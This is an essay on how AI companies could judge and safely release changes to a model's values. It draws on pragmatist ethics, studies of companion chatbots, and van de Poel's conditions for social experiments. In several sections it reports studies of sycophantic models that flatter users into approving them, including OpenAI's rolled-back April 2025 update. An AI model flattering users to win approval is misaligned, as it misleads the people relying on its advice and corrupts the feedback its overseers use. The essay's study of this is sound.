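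According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard objection to Dewey's theory of value is that trying out a rule shows what it leads to, but people can judge the results only by some end they already accept. If they test that end by its own results, they need a further end to judge those, and so on. So either people know some ultimate good independently of experience, or they can learn from experiments only how to get what they already want.

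Dewey accepted that every decision takes something for granted, but denied that it must be the same thing every time. A man who usually buys cheap, hard-wearing suits may need one for job interviews. Looking at the suits on the rack, he finds that style now matters more to him than durability, which he could not have learned from his old priorities. The daughter might likewise put safety first until her mother spends a trial month in a care home, where she stops reading and no longer phones her friends.

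This answers the charge of an endless regress, since people can examine each of their values at some point while relying on the others. But it doesn't show that they will agree. The son could watch the same month and conclude that a quiet, safe mother is what he wanted. Anyone who studies a value change therefore has to state a standard, and pragmatists offer several.

### Three standards of improvement

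One standard is whether a change solves a problem, which can be judged without a picture of the perfect society. Philip Kitcher treats morality as a social technology that people developed to deal with conflicts arising from their limited sympathy for one another, and counts a change as progress if it helps morality do that job better. Rahel Jaeggi's *Progress and Regression* describes progress as a process in which a society solves its problems by learning from experience, and regression as a failure to learn.

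Fuerstein objects that Jaeggi can't tell learning from its opposite without relying on moral views about outcomes. Supporters of the AfD, a far-right German party, would say experience taught them that mass immigration failed. Fuerstein and Jaeggi agree that these supporters are wrong, but Fuerstein would explain why by pointing to the facts and to people's rights, not to how the supporters reached their view. Jaeggi can reply that such movements shut out reality. Fuerstein answers that people who accept the same facts can still disagree about what kind of society to build.

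It also matters whose problem a change solves. The daughter wants her mother to move and her mother won't, so an answer that solves one's problem may make the other's worse.

Fuerstein prefers a standard he finds in Dewey, which he calls deep satisfaction. A change is progress if the people it affects, the mother as well as the daughter, are more content with the new arrangement after thinking it over with good information and sympathy for one another. But the standard rests on liberal principles, so Fuerstein admits that it will rank some societies above others, such as Sweden above Pakistan on the treatment of women. A company that applied it worldwide would side against users who think the head of a family should decide.

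Anderson's work suggests a third standard, the correction of a known bias. Researchers could give a model the same story about a sick parent twice, once from a daughter and once from a son. If it advises daughters to cut their working hours and sons to hire help, a change that removes the difference is an improvement, even if people disagree about how much care children owe their parents. The test is narrow, because a model that gave everyone the same bad advice would pass. It also requires agreement that the child's sex is irrelevant to the advice.

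For a widely used model, informed endorsement by everyone affected seems the best main standard, because it also counts people who never use the model. Tests for bias can expose endorsement that rests on prejudice. Looking for problems is a good way to decide what to change, but it doesn't determine whose problems to fix first.

### Approval, welfare, opinions and conduct

Researchers can't observe informed endorsement directly, so they infer it from things they can measure. User approval is the easiest of these to collect. It can show that people find a model usable and that it serves their own purposes, but people also approve of being agreed with. In the quarrel experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated flattering replies about 9 percent higher in quality. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026),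 500 people talked briefly with three unlabeled models, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6 percent chose the flattering one. These people often said that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose another model to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

An average rating can also reflect who the users are. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), a model that expressed an affirmative view and one that expressed a critical view got about equal satisfaction ratings overall, but people preferred the one that agreed with them. If most of a company's users already favor independence, a model that favors it too will score well.

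First impressions also fade. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to a model every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions act like a friend and others more distant. In the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, and people never found the friendlier versions noticeably more helpful.

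Welfare measures, such as scales of loneliness or depression, can pick up effects that users don't connect with the model. But they can mislead, because people can feel better without acting better. A man who misses his mother's birthday may feel fine if his model excuses him and worse if it tells him to ring her. When welfare is measured also matters. Kirk and colleagues found that the friendlier versions lifted people's mood right after a conversation but had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health after a month.

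Without random assignment, it is also hard to tell what caused a change in welfare. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the AI companion service Character.AI for about a year and found that sustained companionship use predicted lower well-being. But people may turn to a companion because their lives are getting worse, and only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey.

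Surveys of moral opinion can show whether changing a model's values altered what people believe, for example about overruling a parent. A shift toward the model's values is evidence that it influenced users, but a worse model could have influenced them just as much. Even signs of open-mindedness are ambiguous. According to *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people who had talked with a chatbot that opposed their view were more likely to shift their stance when they later discussed the issue with other people. They may have weighed the arguments better, or they may just have become less sure of their views.

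Conduct is harder to fake than survey answers because it takes time or effort. At the end of their month in Kirk and colleagues' study, participants could give up extra time to say goodbye to the model, and 44 percent did. Those who did had also reported more sadness when conversations ended, which suggests that their survey answers reflected what they felt.

The same act can be good or bad, though. An apology may mend a friendship, or it may come from someone whose partner bullies them. How people feel about their lives can also change while their conduct stays the same. In a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people who discussed personal problems with a flattering model ended up less satisfied with their social lives than people who used a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Both groups spent just as much time with others, so a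 researcher who measured only that would have missed the effect.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published an early trial that tried to measure more than approval. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice. They also assigned each person to personal topics, such as what they were most grateful for, to impersonal topics, or to a free choice, which made nine groups in all. The four outcomes were loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive, harmful use.

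At the end of the trial, participants were on average slightly less lonely but also socialized slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. The comparisons between groups are more reliable. At equal amounts of use, people who discussed personal topics were lonelier than those who chose their topics freely, but less dependent on the chatbot. To call this better or worse overall, someone would have to decide how much loneliness a given drop in dependence is worth.

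Voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same time with the chatbot, though these advantages shrank with heavy use. However, people with the engaging voice used ChatGPT for longer, 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text. If the voice caused the longer use, and longer use did harm, then comparing people at equal usage leaves out a harm caused by the voice. The heaviest users fared worst, but the trial can't show that long use was the cause, because participants chose how long to talk.

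The companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), gives two further reasons for caution. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished the trial. The researchers also first measured dependence after a week of use, so any dependence that formed in the first few days counts as part of the starting point. Phang and colleagues believe that users should know about experiments on their emotional well-being and opt in to them, which they give as the reason OpenAI didn't run the trial on its ordinary customers.

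OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the two teams' joint summary, warns that a small group of people accounts for most emotional use, so averages across all users may not reveal its effects. The trial varied voices and topics, not moral outlooks, so it can't show whether any value change was an improvement. But it shows that a company can measure several outcomes with consenting users.

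Later trials filled some of the gaps. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared users of Replika, a companion chatbot, with people assigned to an activity without AI, and Ibrahim and colleagues also included a group without AI. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) showed why a comparison group matters even for simple questions. In that study, 992 people sought relationship advice on five consecutive days from models that did or didn't draw on personal information. Repeated use accounted for most of the change in how competent, useful and close the model seemed. If every participant had used a personalized model, the researchers might have attributed that change to personalization.

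### When a model shapes the people who judge it

Using a model can change what people want from models. In Kirk and colleagues' study, participants who used the friendlier versions for a month were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than those who used the distant ones. They also saw the model more as a friend and were somewhat more inclined to believe that AI is conscious. Among a separate group who had only one conversation, the friendlier versions had no detectable effect on interest in companionship a month later. If a company had asked the first group whether to keep the friendly model, their answers would have been partly a result of using it.

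Such people are contaminated judges, because their approval may be an effect of the change and not evidence for it. Suppose users of a new version rate it *g* points higher than other users rate the old one. Then

$$g = m + s$$

where *m* is how much better the new version is by the standards users had at the start, and *s* is how far using it has moved those standards in its favor. A gap of 6 points could mean that *m* is 6 and *s* is 0, or that *m* is −2 and *s* is 8. In the second case, users would have rejected the change if they had judged it by their original standards. An A/B test measures only the sum, however many people take part.

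Not all of *s* should be treated as corruption, because experience also teaches people what to value, as when a beginner learns to hear what is good in a difficult piece of music. Kirk and colleagues' participants gradually warmed to the distant versions, whose ratings for engagement rose by about a fifth of a point per session. They may just have got used to these versions, or they may have come to appreciate a model that focused on the task. Discarding every judgment that experience had changed would also discard much of what people learned from living without slavery. As in Anderson's account of moral learning, what matters is how the judgment changed, which researchers can investigate in several ways.

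### Fixed criteria, outside judges and disclosure

Writing down criteria before the release prevents a company from picking its measures afterwards, and it also stops users' new standards from replacing the old ones unnoticed. Ibrahim and colleagues, for example, listed four main outcomes in advance and kept a separate list of exploratory measures. Compared with the neutral model, the flattering model clearly affected one main outcome, how readily people would turn to the AI instead of friends and family for advice. It had no clear effect on feeling understood by other people, on humility or on how highly people rated themselves. Because the lists were made first, readers can tell that the drop in social satisfaction was an exploratory result, which needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

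Dewey would object that people should revise their ends as they learn. They still can, as long as the company also reports the result by the original criteria and explains what prompted the revision.

Judges who haven't used the changed model avoid the problem more directly. Cheng and colleagues, for example, used the verdicts of Reddit members, whom the models' answers could not have swayed. But such judges hear only one side of the story, and Cheng and colleagues note that their human comparisons probably reflect American norms. Judges with no experience of AI are also becoming scarce. A third of Kirk and colleagues' participants had used it for company or emotional support in the past year. For most purposes it is enough that the judges haven't used the version being tested, though they may miss what its users have learned.

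A delayed group gets the change some weeks after the first group. Until then, it serves as a comparison group and can also help to estimate *s*. Researchers could ask everyone to rate the same ten written exchanges at the start and again just before the delayed group switches. Because the exchanges stay the same, if the first group's ratings shift and the delayed group's don't, the change has shifted people's standards. If the delayed group's ratings shift in the same way after it switches, the evidence is stronger. But everyone eventually gets the change, so the comparison can't reveal effects that take years.

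Finally, researchers can ask people for their views before and after a change, and explain the change before asking the last time. Akbulut and colleagues told participants at the end which version they had used and offered to delete their data. A study of a value change could then ask whether people still approved. If support collapses once people know that a model was built to agree with them, their earlier approval depended on not knowing this. Support that survives is better evidence of improvement, but disclosure doesn't restore people's old standards, just as warnings of political bias left most of ChatGPT's effect on beliefs in place. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't label the models in their choice test, so it is still unknown how many people would knowingly choose flattery.

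### A study of a model that challenges users more often

Suppose a company wants its assistant to challenge users more often about their personal plans. Before helping, the model would give the strongest consideration against the plan and describe how the other person involved might see it. The evidence that flattery does harm doesn't settle whether this would be an improvement, because Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics on which users were considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. Many of the plans people bring to an assistant are sensible, and someone with a sensible plan may be worse off if a model talks them out of it.

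People may also resent the challenge. In *Polite But Boring?* (2026), some participants thought a chatbot that challenged them was rude, and one found it strange that the chatbot questioned a decision not to vote.

The study would recruit 4,000 consenting adults, each paired with a consenting relative, partner or friend. Half of the pairs would get the challenging version at once and half after twelve weeks. If four in five pairs stay, each group would have 1,600 pairs, enough to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. Before each conversation about a disagreement with the other person, users would write down what they planned to do. A month later, both people would report what happened, and the other person wouldn't know which version the user had.

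A panel of people who have never used the new version would read both sides' accounts and judge each plan, without seeing the model's replies. Half the panel would generally put independence first, and the other half family duty. The main analysis would use only plans that both halves call sound or both call unwise. The table shows what might happen to 1,000 such plans, 300 of them unwise.

| | Unwise plans dropped | Sound plans dropped |
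|---|---|---|
| Current model | 30 (10%) | 35 (5%) |
| New model, if its challenges are well aimed | 90 (30%) | 42 (6%) |
| New model, if it only makes people doubt themselves | 90 (30%) | 175 (25%) |

Both versions of the new model would triple the number of unwise plans that people drop, so a company that counted only those plans would call either version a success. But the second version would also lead 140 people to drop a sound plan while saving 60 from an unwise one.

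The company would publish in advance the criteria for counting the change as an improvement. Users would have to drop more unwise plans, and the results would have to rule out an increase of more than three percentage points in the share of sound plans they dropped. The people users had named would have to report fairer treatment, and distress could not rise by more than 0.1 standard deviations in either group. After reading a plain description of the change, most people in each group would have to want to keep it.

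The results would count against the change if it caused people to give up more sound plans than unwise ones, if the other people involved reported worse treatment, or if distress rose by more than the limit. Bias would also count against it, such as the model challenging women more often than men who tell the same story. The company could test for this before anyone took part.

Higher or lower user satisfaction alone wouldn't show whether the change was a moral improvement, and neither would a shift in users' moral opinions toward the model's. If users of the new version also began to rate the ten written exchanges differently, the researchers could test whether they had learned something by asking them to predict how the other person saw the disagreement and comparing this with that person's own answer. Better predictions would suggest learning, though a manipulative person can predict well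 too. If predictions hadn't improved, the new ratings would be weak evidence of moral improvement.

Users might also dislike the challenges while the people around them benefit. The study could measure both effects, but it couldn't determine how much annoyance to one person is justified by a fairer hearing for another. It would also miss some of the people most at risk, because someone planning to leave a violent partner is unlikely to enroll with that partner. For these people, the company would need separate evidence and probably a separate rule.

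The panel splits on the remaining plans. If the challenging version led more families to let a frail parent stay at home, the half that puts independence first might welcome that result and the other half might not. The researchers would know how the change affected those families, but they would have to side with one half of the panel to call it an improvement.

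## Conditions for keeping a release within bounds

People may never agree on whether a model should put an elderly parent's independence first, but a company can still limit how many people a new value reaches while its effects are unknown, monitor how it affects them, and let them opt out. Engineers and philosophers have discussed such measures since the 1980s, mostly for power stations and chemicals.

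### Technology as a social experiment

Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger's textbook *Ethics in Engineering* (1983) described engineering as social experimentation, because engineers put products into use before anyone knows all their effects. They proposed informed consent as the main test of whether such an experiment is acceptable. In 1994 Wolfgang Krohn and Johannes Weyer wrote of "real-world experiments" in which society is the laboratory. A European expert group warned in 2007 of serious ethical problems if citizens were routinely enrolled in "experiments which are not called by name".

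The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel turned this idea into a list of conditions, which came out of a research project that ran from 2011 to 2016. According to 4TU.Ethics and Technology's *New Technologies as Social Experiments*, the project treated the introduction of a technology as an ongoing experiment, whereas supporters and opponents usually argue as if society decides about it only once.

Van de Poel calls a technology experimental as long as people have little experience of using it. A new bridge of a familiar design isn't experimental, but Google Glass was. Nuclear power has been in use for more than fifty years, but it is still experimental in that its waste has to stay safe for 10,000 years. Similarly, people may have plenty of experience using an AI assistant to check spelling, but none of how giving it a new value will affect families who ask it for advice.

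Mollen (2025), in *LLMs beyond the lab*, cites critics who find the label "experiment" irrelevant or think it stretches the word so far that it becomes meaningless. Most of the conditions apply even without the label. Someone who calls a release an ordinary product launch can still ask who is monitoring its effects and who can stop it.

### Why van de Poel doesn't rely on individual consent

Nobody can identify everyone a new technology will affect. When a daughter asks an AI model about her 81-year-old mother, the company that released the model doesn't know who the mother is or which relatives will end up caring for her. Even if the company could ask them all, requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto, however large the benefit to everyone else. Patients in a drug trial mostly bear their own risks, so one person can refuse without stopping the others. A nuclear meltdown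 would harm a whole region, but no nuclear power station could open if every resident had to agree. Consent also requires information, and a new technology has some effects that nobody knows about.

Martin and Schinzinger tried to keep consent workable by letting a group of similar people give it on behalf of the rest. Van de Poel replies that if the group must be unanimous, each member again has a veto, and if a majority is enough, the result is no longer really consent.

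The veto argument is weaker for AI models than for power stations, because a company can give a model with a new value to users who agree and leave the others with the old one. The argument applies fully only to values that depend on nearly everyone sharing them, such as honesty in job references. The other two arguments carry over well, because the mother remains unidentified and nobody can tell the daughter what a year of slightly different advice will do.

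Van de Poel therefore went back to the principles behind consent. He sorted the articles of the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the Common Rule under four principles from medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy and acting justly. Then he rewrote the requirements to fit technologies whose risks are shared and partly unknown. He replaced each person's consent with approval by a democratic body. Because a majority could sacrifice a few people for the rest, he added rights to influence the experiment and to leave it, and protection for the vulnerable.

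### Scoring a value change

Suppose a company revises its published principles so that its model gives more weight to older people's independence. The company trains a new version, checks its answers with automated tests, runs a two-week A/B test and then releases it to everyone over two days.

Several of the scores below rely on OpenAI's account of its own practice. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states that any employee can propose a change and that staff from many departments approve the final text. Users can override many of the model's defaults by asking, and extra safeguards apply to people under 18. The scores are judgments, and a reasonable reader could put several of them one step higher or lower.

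| Principle | Condition | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 1. Other reasonable ways of learning come first | Partly met | Tests check the model's answers, but no families try the change as volunteers |
| | 2. Someone monitors data and risks, and protects privacy | Partly met | The company tracks answers and complaints, but not what families do |
| | 3. The experimenter can and will adapt or stop | Met | OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering update within four days |
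| | 4. Risks stay contained as far as is reasonable | Partly met | Fixed rules limit dangerous answers, but every user gets the change |
| | 5. The experiment grows in deliberate steps | Partly met | The A/B test is small, but the next step is everyone |
| | 6. The set-up stays flexible and avoids lock-in | Partly met | The company can edit the model again, but users come to rely on it |
| | 7. The experiment doesn't undermine resilience | Partly met | Rival models remain, but one mistake reaches all of this model's users |
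| Doing good | 8. Social benefits are a reasonable expectation | Met | Some parents would probably keep homes they want to keep |
| | 9. Responsibilities are clear | Partly met | Staff approve the principles, but nobody has the job of following up on families |
| Respecting autonomy | 10. Subjects know about the experiment | Partly met | Anyone can read the principles, but users don't learn when answers change |
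| | 11. A democratically legitimate body approves | Unmet | Only the company's staff approve |
| | 12. Subjects can influence the experiment | Partly met | Users can send feedback, but it binds nobody |
| | 13. Subjects can withdraw | Partly met | The daughter can ask for different advice or leave, but her mother can't |
| Acting justly | 14. Vulnerable people stay out, get extra protection or gain most | Partly met | Minors have extra safeguards, but frail parents have none |
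| | 15. Hazards and benefits fall fairly | Unmet | Nobody checks whether users gain at their parents' expense |
| | 16. Harm is reversible, or victims get compensation | Unmet | A rollback can't mend a broken hip, and the company has no plan to pay for one |

The change meets two conditions, partly meets eleven and fails three. That total makes the company look better than it should, because one short A/B test counts as partly meeting conditions 1, 2 and 5. Condition 8 is also easy to meet. Van de Poel deliberately requires only some expected benefit, since weighing benefits against risks takes knowledge that nobody has yet.

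Van de Poel treats each condition as binding unless a stronger moral reason overrides it. In *New Technologies as Social Experiments* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2016), the philosopher John Danaher wondered whether some conditions are essential and whether society could drop others for the sake of progress. Monitoring is the condition most likely to be essential for a value change, because a company that doesn't know what happened to the families can't tell when to stop, learn from growing slowly, or identify whom to compensate.

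### Adapting the conditions to AI

Van de Poel later helped turn the sixteen conditions into working procedures for AI in schools. *Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions* (Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues, 2025) sorts AI tools into six levels by how much the teacher still controls. Developers would test a prototype in a controlled setting, then in a field experiment, and then in another with a representative sample. From level four, where the teacher no longer supervises every moment, these stages are compulsory, and researchers must also ask pupils and teachers about problems instead of waiting for reports.

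At every level above the first, researchers would write down in advance why they expect the tool to work, who is responsible for what, and when they would stop. At level six, where no teacher supervises, a public committee would have to decide. Dekker and colleagues take this idea from American biosafety rules, which let local committees refer high-risk research to a national body that holds public hearings.

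On this scale, a general assistant belongs near the top, since nobody supervises the daughter when she types her question at night. But a trivial edit to the model's tone would then need the same public hearing as a new policy on assisted dying. A better trigger for hearings on value changes would combine how many people a change reaches, how sharply they disagree about it, and how lasting the decisions that depend on it are. Dekker and colleagues have not tested their procedures, which they wrote for researchers and ethics committees, not for companies working to a launch date.

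Mollen raises the more basic doubt that monitoring may not lead to repairs. An engineer can redesign a faulty toaster but can't change a language model as directly in response to a single bad outcome, and a school that rents a model can only stop using it. This is too pessimistic about the model's own developer. In April 2025 OpenAI reduced its model's flattery with a new system prompt, then rolled the model back. Both repairs were crude, but OpenAI could make them because it controlled the model.

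### How large each step can be

A simple calculation shows how large the steps of a staged release can safely be. Suppose *n* people have had the change and none of them has come to serious harm. The true rate of harm, *p*, may still be above zero. The highest rate that would leave a 5 percent chance of seeing no cases satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the next group is *g* times as large, the number of cases to expect in it is at most about

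$$gn \times \frac{3}{n} = 3g$$

If a trial on 10,000 people finds no cases, the company should expect no more than about 30 when it expands to 100,000 people, or 300,000 if it goes straight to a billion. Expanding tenfold at a time, it would reach a billion in five steps. With four weeks of monitoring before each step, the release would take 20 weeks.

The ceiling covers only harms that appear within those four weeks and that somebody recognizes. For advice about care homes, the company would have to wait much longer, or keep watching for harms after everyone has the change.

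### Volunteers, comparison groups and rival defaults

Opt-in testing suits the earliest step of a release. Volunteers know what they are trying, can stop, and can answer questions about their families that a company shouldn't put to unsuspecting customers. But they are likely to be more confident with AI and less desperate than the users a company most needs to know about. A good result with volunteers is therefore a reason to expand to the next group, but not to release the model to everyone.

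A lasting comparison group is a set of users who keep the old values for a year or two after the release, are told so, and can switch if they want. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* (Hosseini, Nyholm and colleagues, 2023), which applies van de Poel's conditions to warehouses, cites a finding that shows why such a group is useful. From 2016 to 2019, serious injury rates were 50 percent higher in Amazon warehouses with robots than in those without. The two kinds of warehouse may have differed in other ways, so the robots may not explain the whole gap. But if Amazon had installed robots everywhere at once, there would have been no warehouses without robots to compare against.

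Companies change their models often, but they can still estimate the effect of each change by withholding it from a separately drawn random 1 percent of users. If a company makes twelve changes in a year, about 89 percent of users get all twelve (0.99¹² ≈ 0.886). This is practical for lines in a model's standing instructions, which a program can combine differently for each user, but much less so for values that come from training, because every combination would need its own model.

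A company could also offer several models with different values. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) mentions future work on multiple defaults that reflect different value systems. If users divided evenly among four defaults, a mistake in one would reach a quarter of them. But people would tend to choose the default that already agrees with them, and each version would reinforce its users' existing views. Choice also protects users from a company's values more than it protects other people affected by what the users choose. The daughter might pick the version that favors safety, and her mother would live with the result.

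### A thousand people's views on the Model Spec

The same publication reports the largest step OpenAI has described toward condition 12. The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of five to twenty requests on which people's values differ, and explained their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers based on the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with people's about 80 percent of the time. They disagreed most over political content, sexual content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

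OpenAI's collective alignment effort led to modest changes in its Model Spec. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular people, but the company refused because of the risk of mass targeting. It also postponed a change that would have allowed erotica for consenting adults.

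OpenAI may have been right to refuse. Participants judged each request in isolation, and nobody asked them to weigh one user's convenience against the effects of a million tailored messages. Still, the exercise was only a consultation. OpenAI chose the requests, decided through internal review which proposals to adopt, and didn't take the final wording back to the participants. It also wrote that public input was less likely to change the rules with the highest authority. Some of the 80 percent agreement may come from the reasoning model's earlier training on human preference data rather than from the Spec.

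A random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so sample size was a problem mainly for results within individual countries. Outside the United States, the average country had about 37 participants, which would give a margin of 16 points even in a random sample. OpenAI did not choose participants at random, and all of them had to read English.

Producing a single rule can leave out minority views. In a follow-up, *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) collected about 15,000 criteria that participants wrote or rated for 986 requests, and condensed them to at most four per request. One request was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted no moral or religious commentary, while others wanted the answer to explain the practice's Islamic context. The short list kept a neutral tone and a mention of gender equality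 but dropped the Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short lists often reflect the dominant views among their participants. When they scored new answers by these criteria, the scores matched the crowd's combined ranking in about 75 percent of comparisons, but an individual's preference in only a little over 60 percent.

In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Liao, Durmus and colleagues trained an Anthropic model on principles from the public. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that this model showed less social bias than one trained on the standard principles, but concludes that AI companies have explored such methods without meaningfully adopting them. Teams that OpenAI funded to collect public views found that opinions often changed, sometimes from one day to the next, so a single vote may not reflect people's lasting views.

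*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) distinguishes collective control from merely feeding people's views into training. Control depends on who takes part at which stage, which decisions are open to them, and how their input affects the outcome. By that standard, a representative body would need to see a change before release, hear from people on both sides, get the evidence from the earlier stages, and have the power to say no.

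Ireland used something similar for abortion, a contested moral question. From 2016 a Citizens' Assembly of 99 randomly selected people and a judge considered the country's abortion law, among other subjects, and recommended a change that voters approved in a 2018 referendum. Its members had time to listen and reconsider, which OpenAI's participants did not. But parliament gave the assembly its authority, and voters made the final decision. No parliament or electorate could give a panel the same authority over a model that people use worldwide. National bodies could approve values for their own countries, but the model would then treat the same mother differently on either side of a border.

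### What the bounds would cost

The most obvious objection to delay is that it withholds benefits. Twenty weeks is a long time to be misled by the current model, and if a company can completely undo a change, waiting may do more harm than it prevents. This is a good reason to let companies correct clear harms at once and have outsiders review the correction afterwards. It is a weaker reason to rush a change to a contested value, because many of the people affected wouldn't consider the change a benefit. Outsiders would also have to review which changes companies made without waiting, or companies would label every change urgent.

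If a company delays a change to its model's values, its rivals may not wait. Few people choose an assistant for its views on elderly parents, so a company would lose little by delaying a change to those views while it released new skills on time. But training can tie values and skills together. OpenAI kept a somewhat flattering version of GPT-4o after the rollback partly because that version was better at math and coding. And if a new value makes people use the product more, as flattery can, a cautious company may lose customers to a careless one when caution matters most.

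Dekker and colleagues worry that strict rules will drive companies to more accommodating countries. Only a common rule would solve this. A rule that applies wherever a company sells, as drug approval does, gives it less reason to move. The European Union's AI Act takes a step in this direction for real-world tests of high-risk systems outside regulatory sandboxes. According to Mollen, the Act requires developers to obtain informed consent and register a plan stating the test's aims and duration. But a chatbot's advice to families probably falls outside the high-risk category, and no such rule could recall open weights that people have already downloaded.

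Small trials also miss effects that appear only at scale. OpenAI says that the use of its own models includes edge cases that "only show up at scale". This is a stronger reason to keep monitoring after the trial than to skip the trial. The company releasing the model can set conditions for withdrawing a change that still apply when everyone has it. Values that work only if everybody shares them could be released first in one whole country, provided that most of their effects stay inside its border.

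The last danger is that approval becomes a formality. Mollen warns that compulsory rules can produce a "checklist" mentality, and a panel that sees only the company's figures, a week before launch, will probably approve whatever it gets. Publishing the panel's reasons and giving it independent access to data would help. Outsiders could also test the panel, as inspectors test airport security by sending fake weapons through the scanners. They could submit a disguised version of the April 2025 update, including its excellent user ratings and its testers' vague unease, and see whether the panel asks for more evidence.
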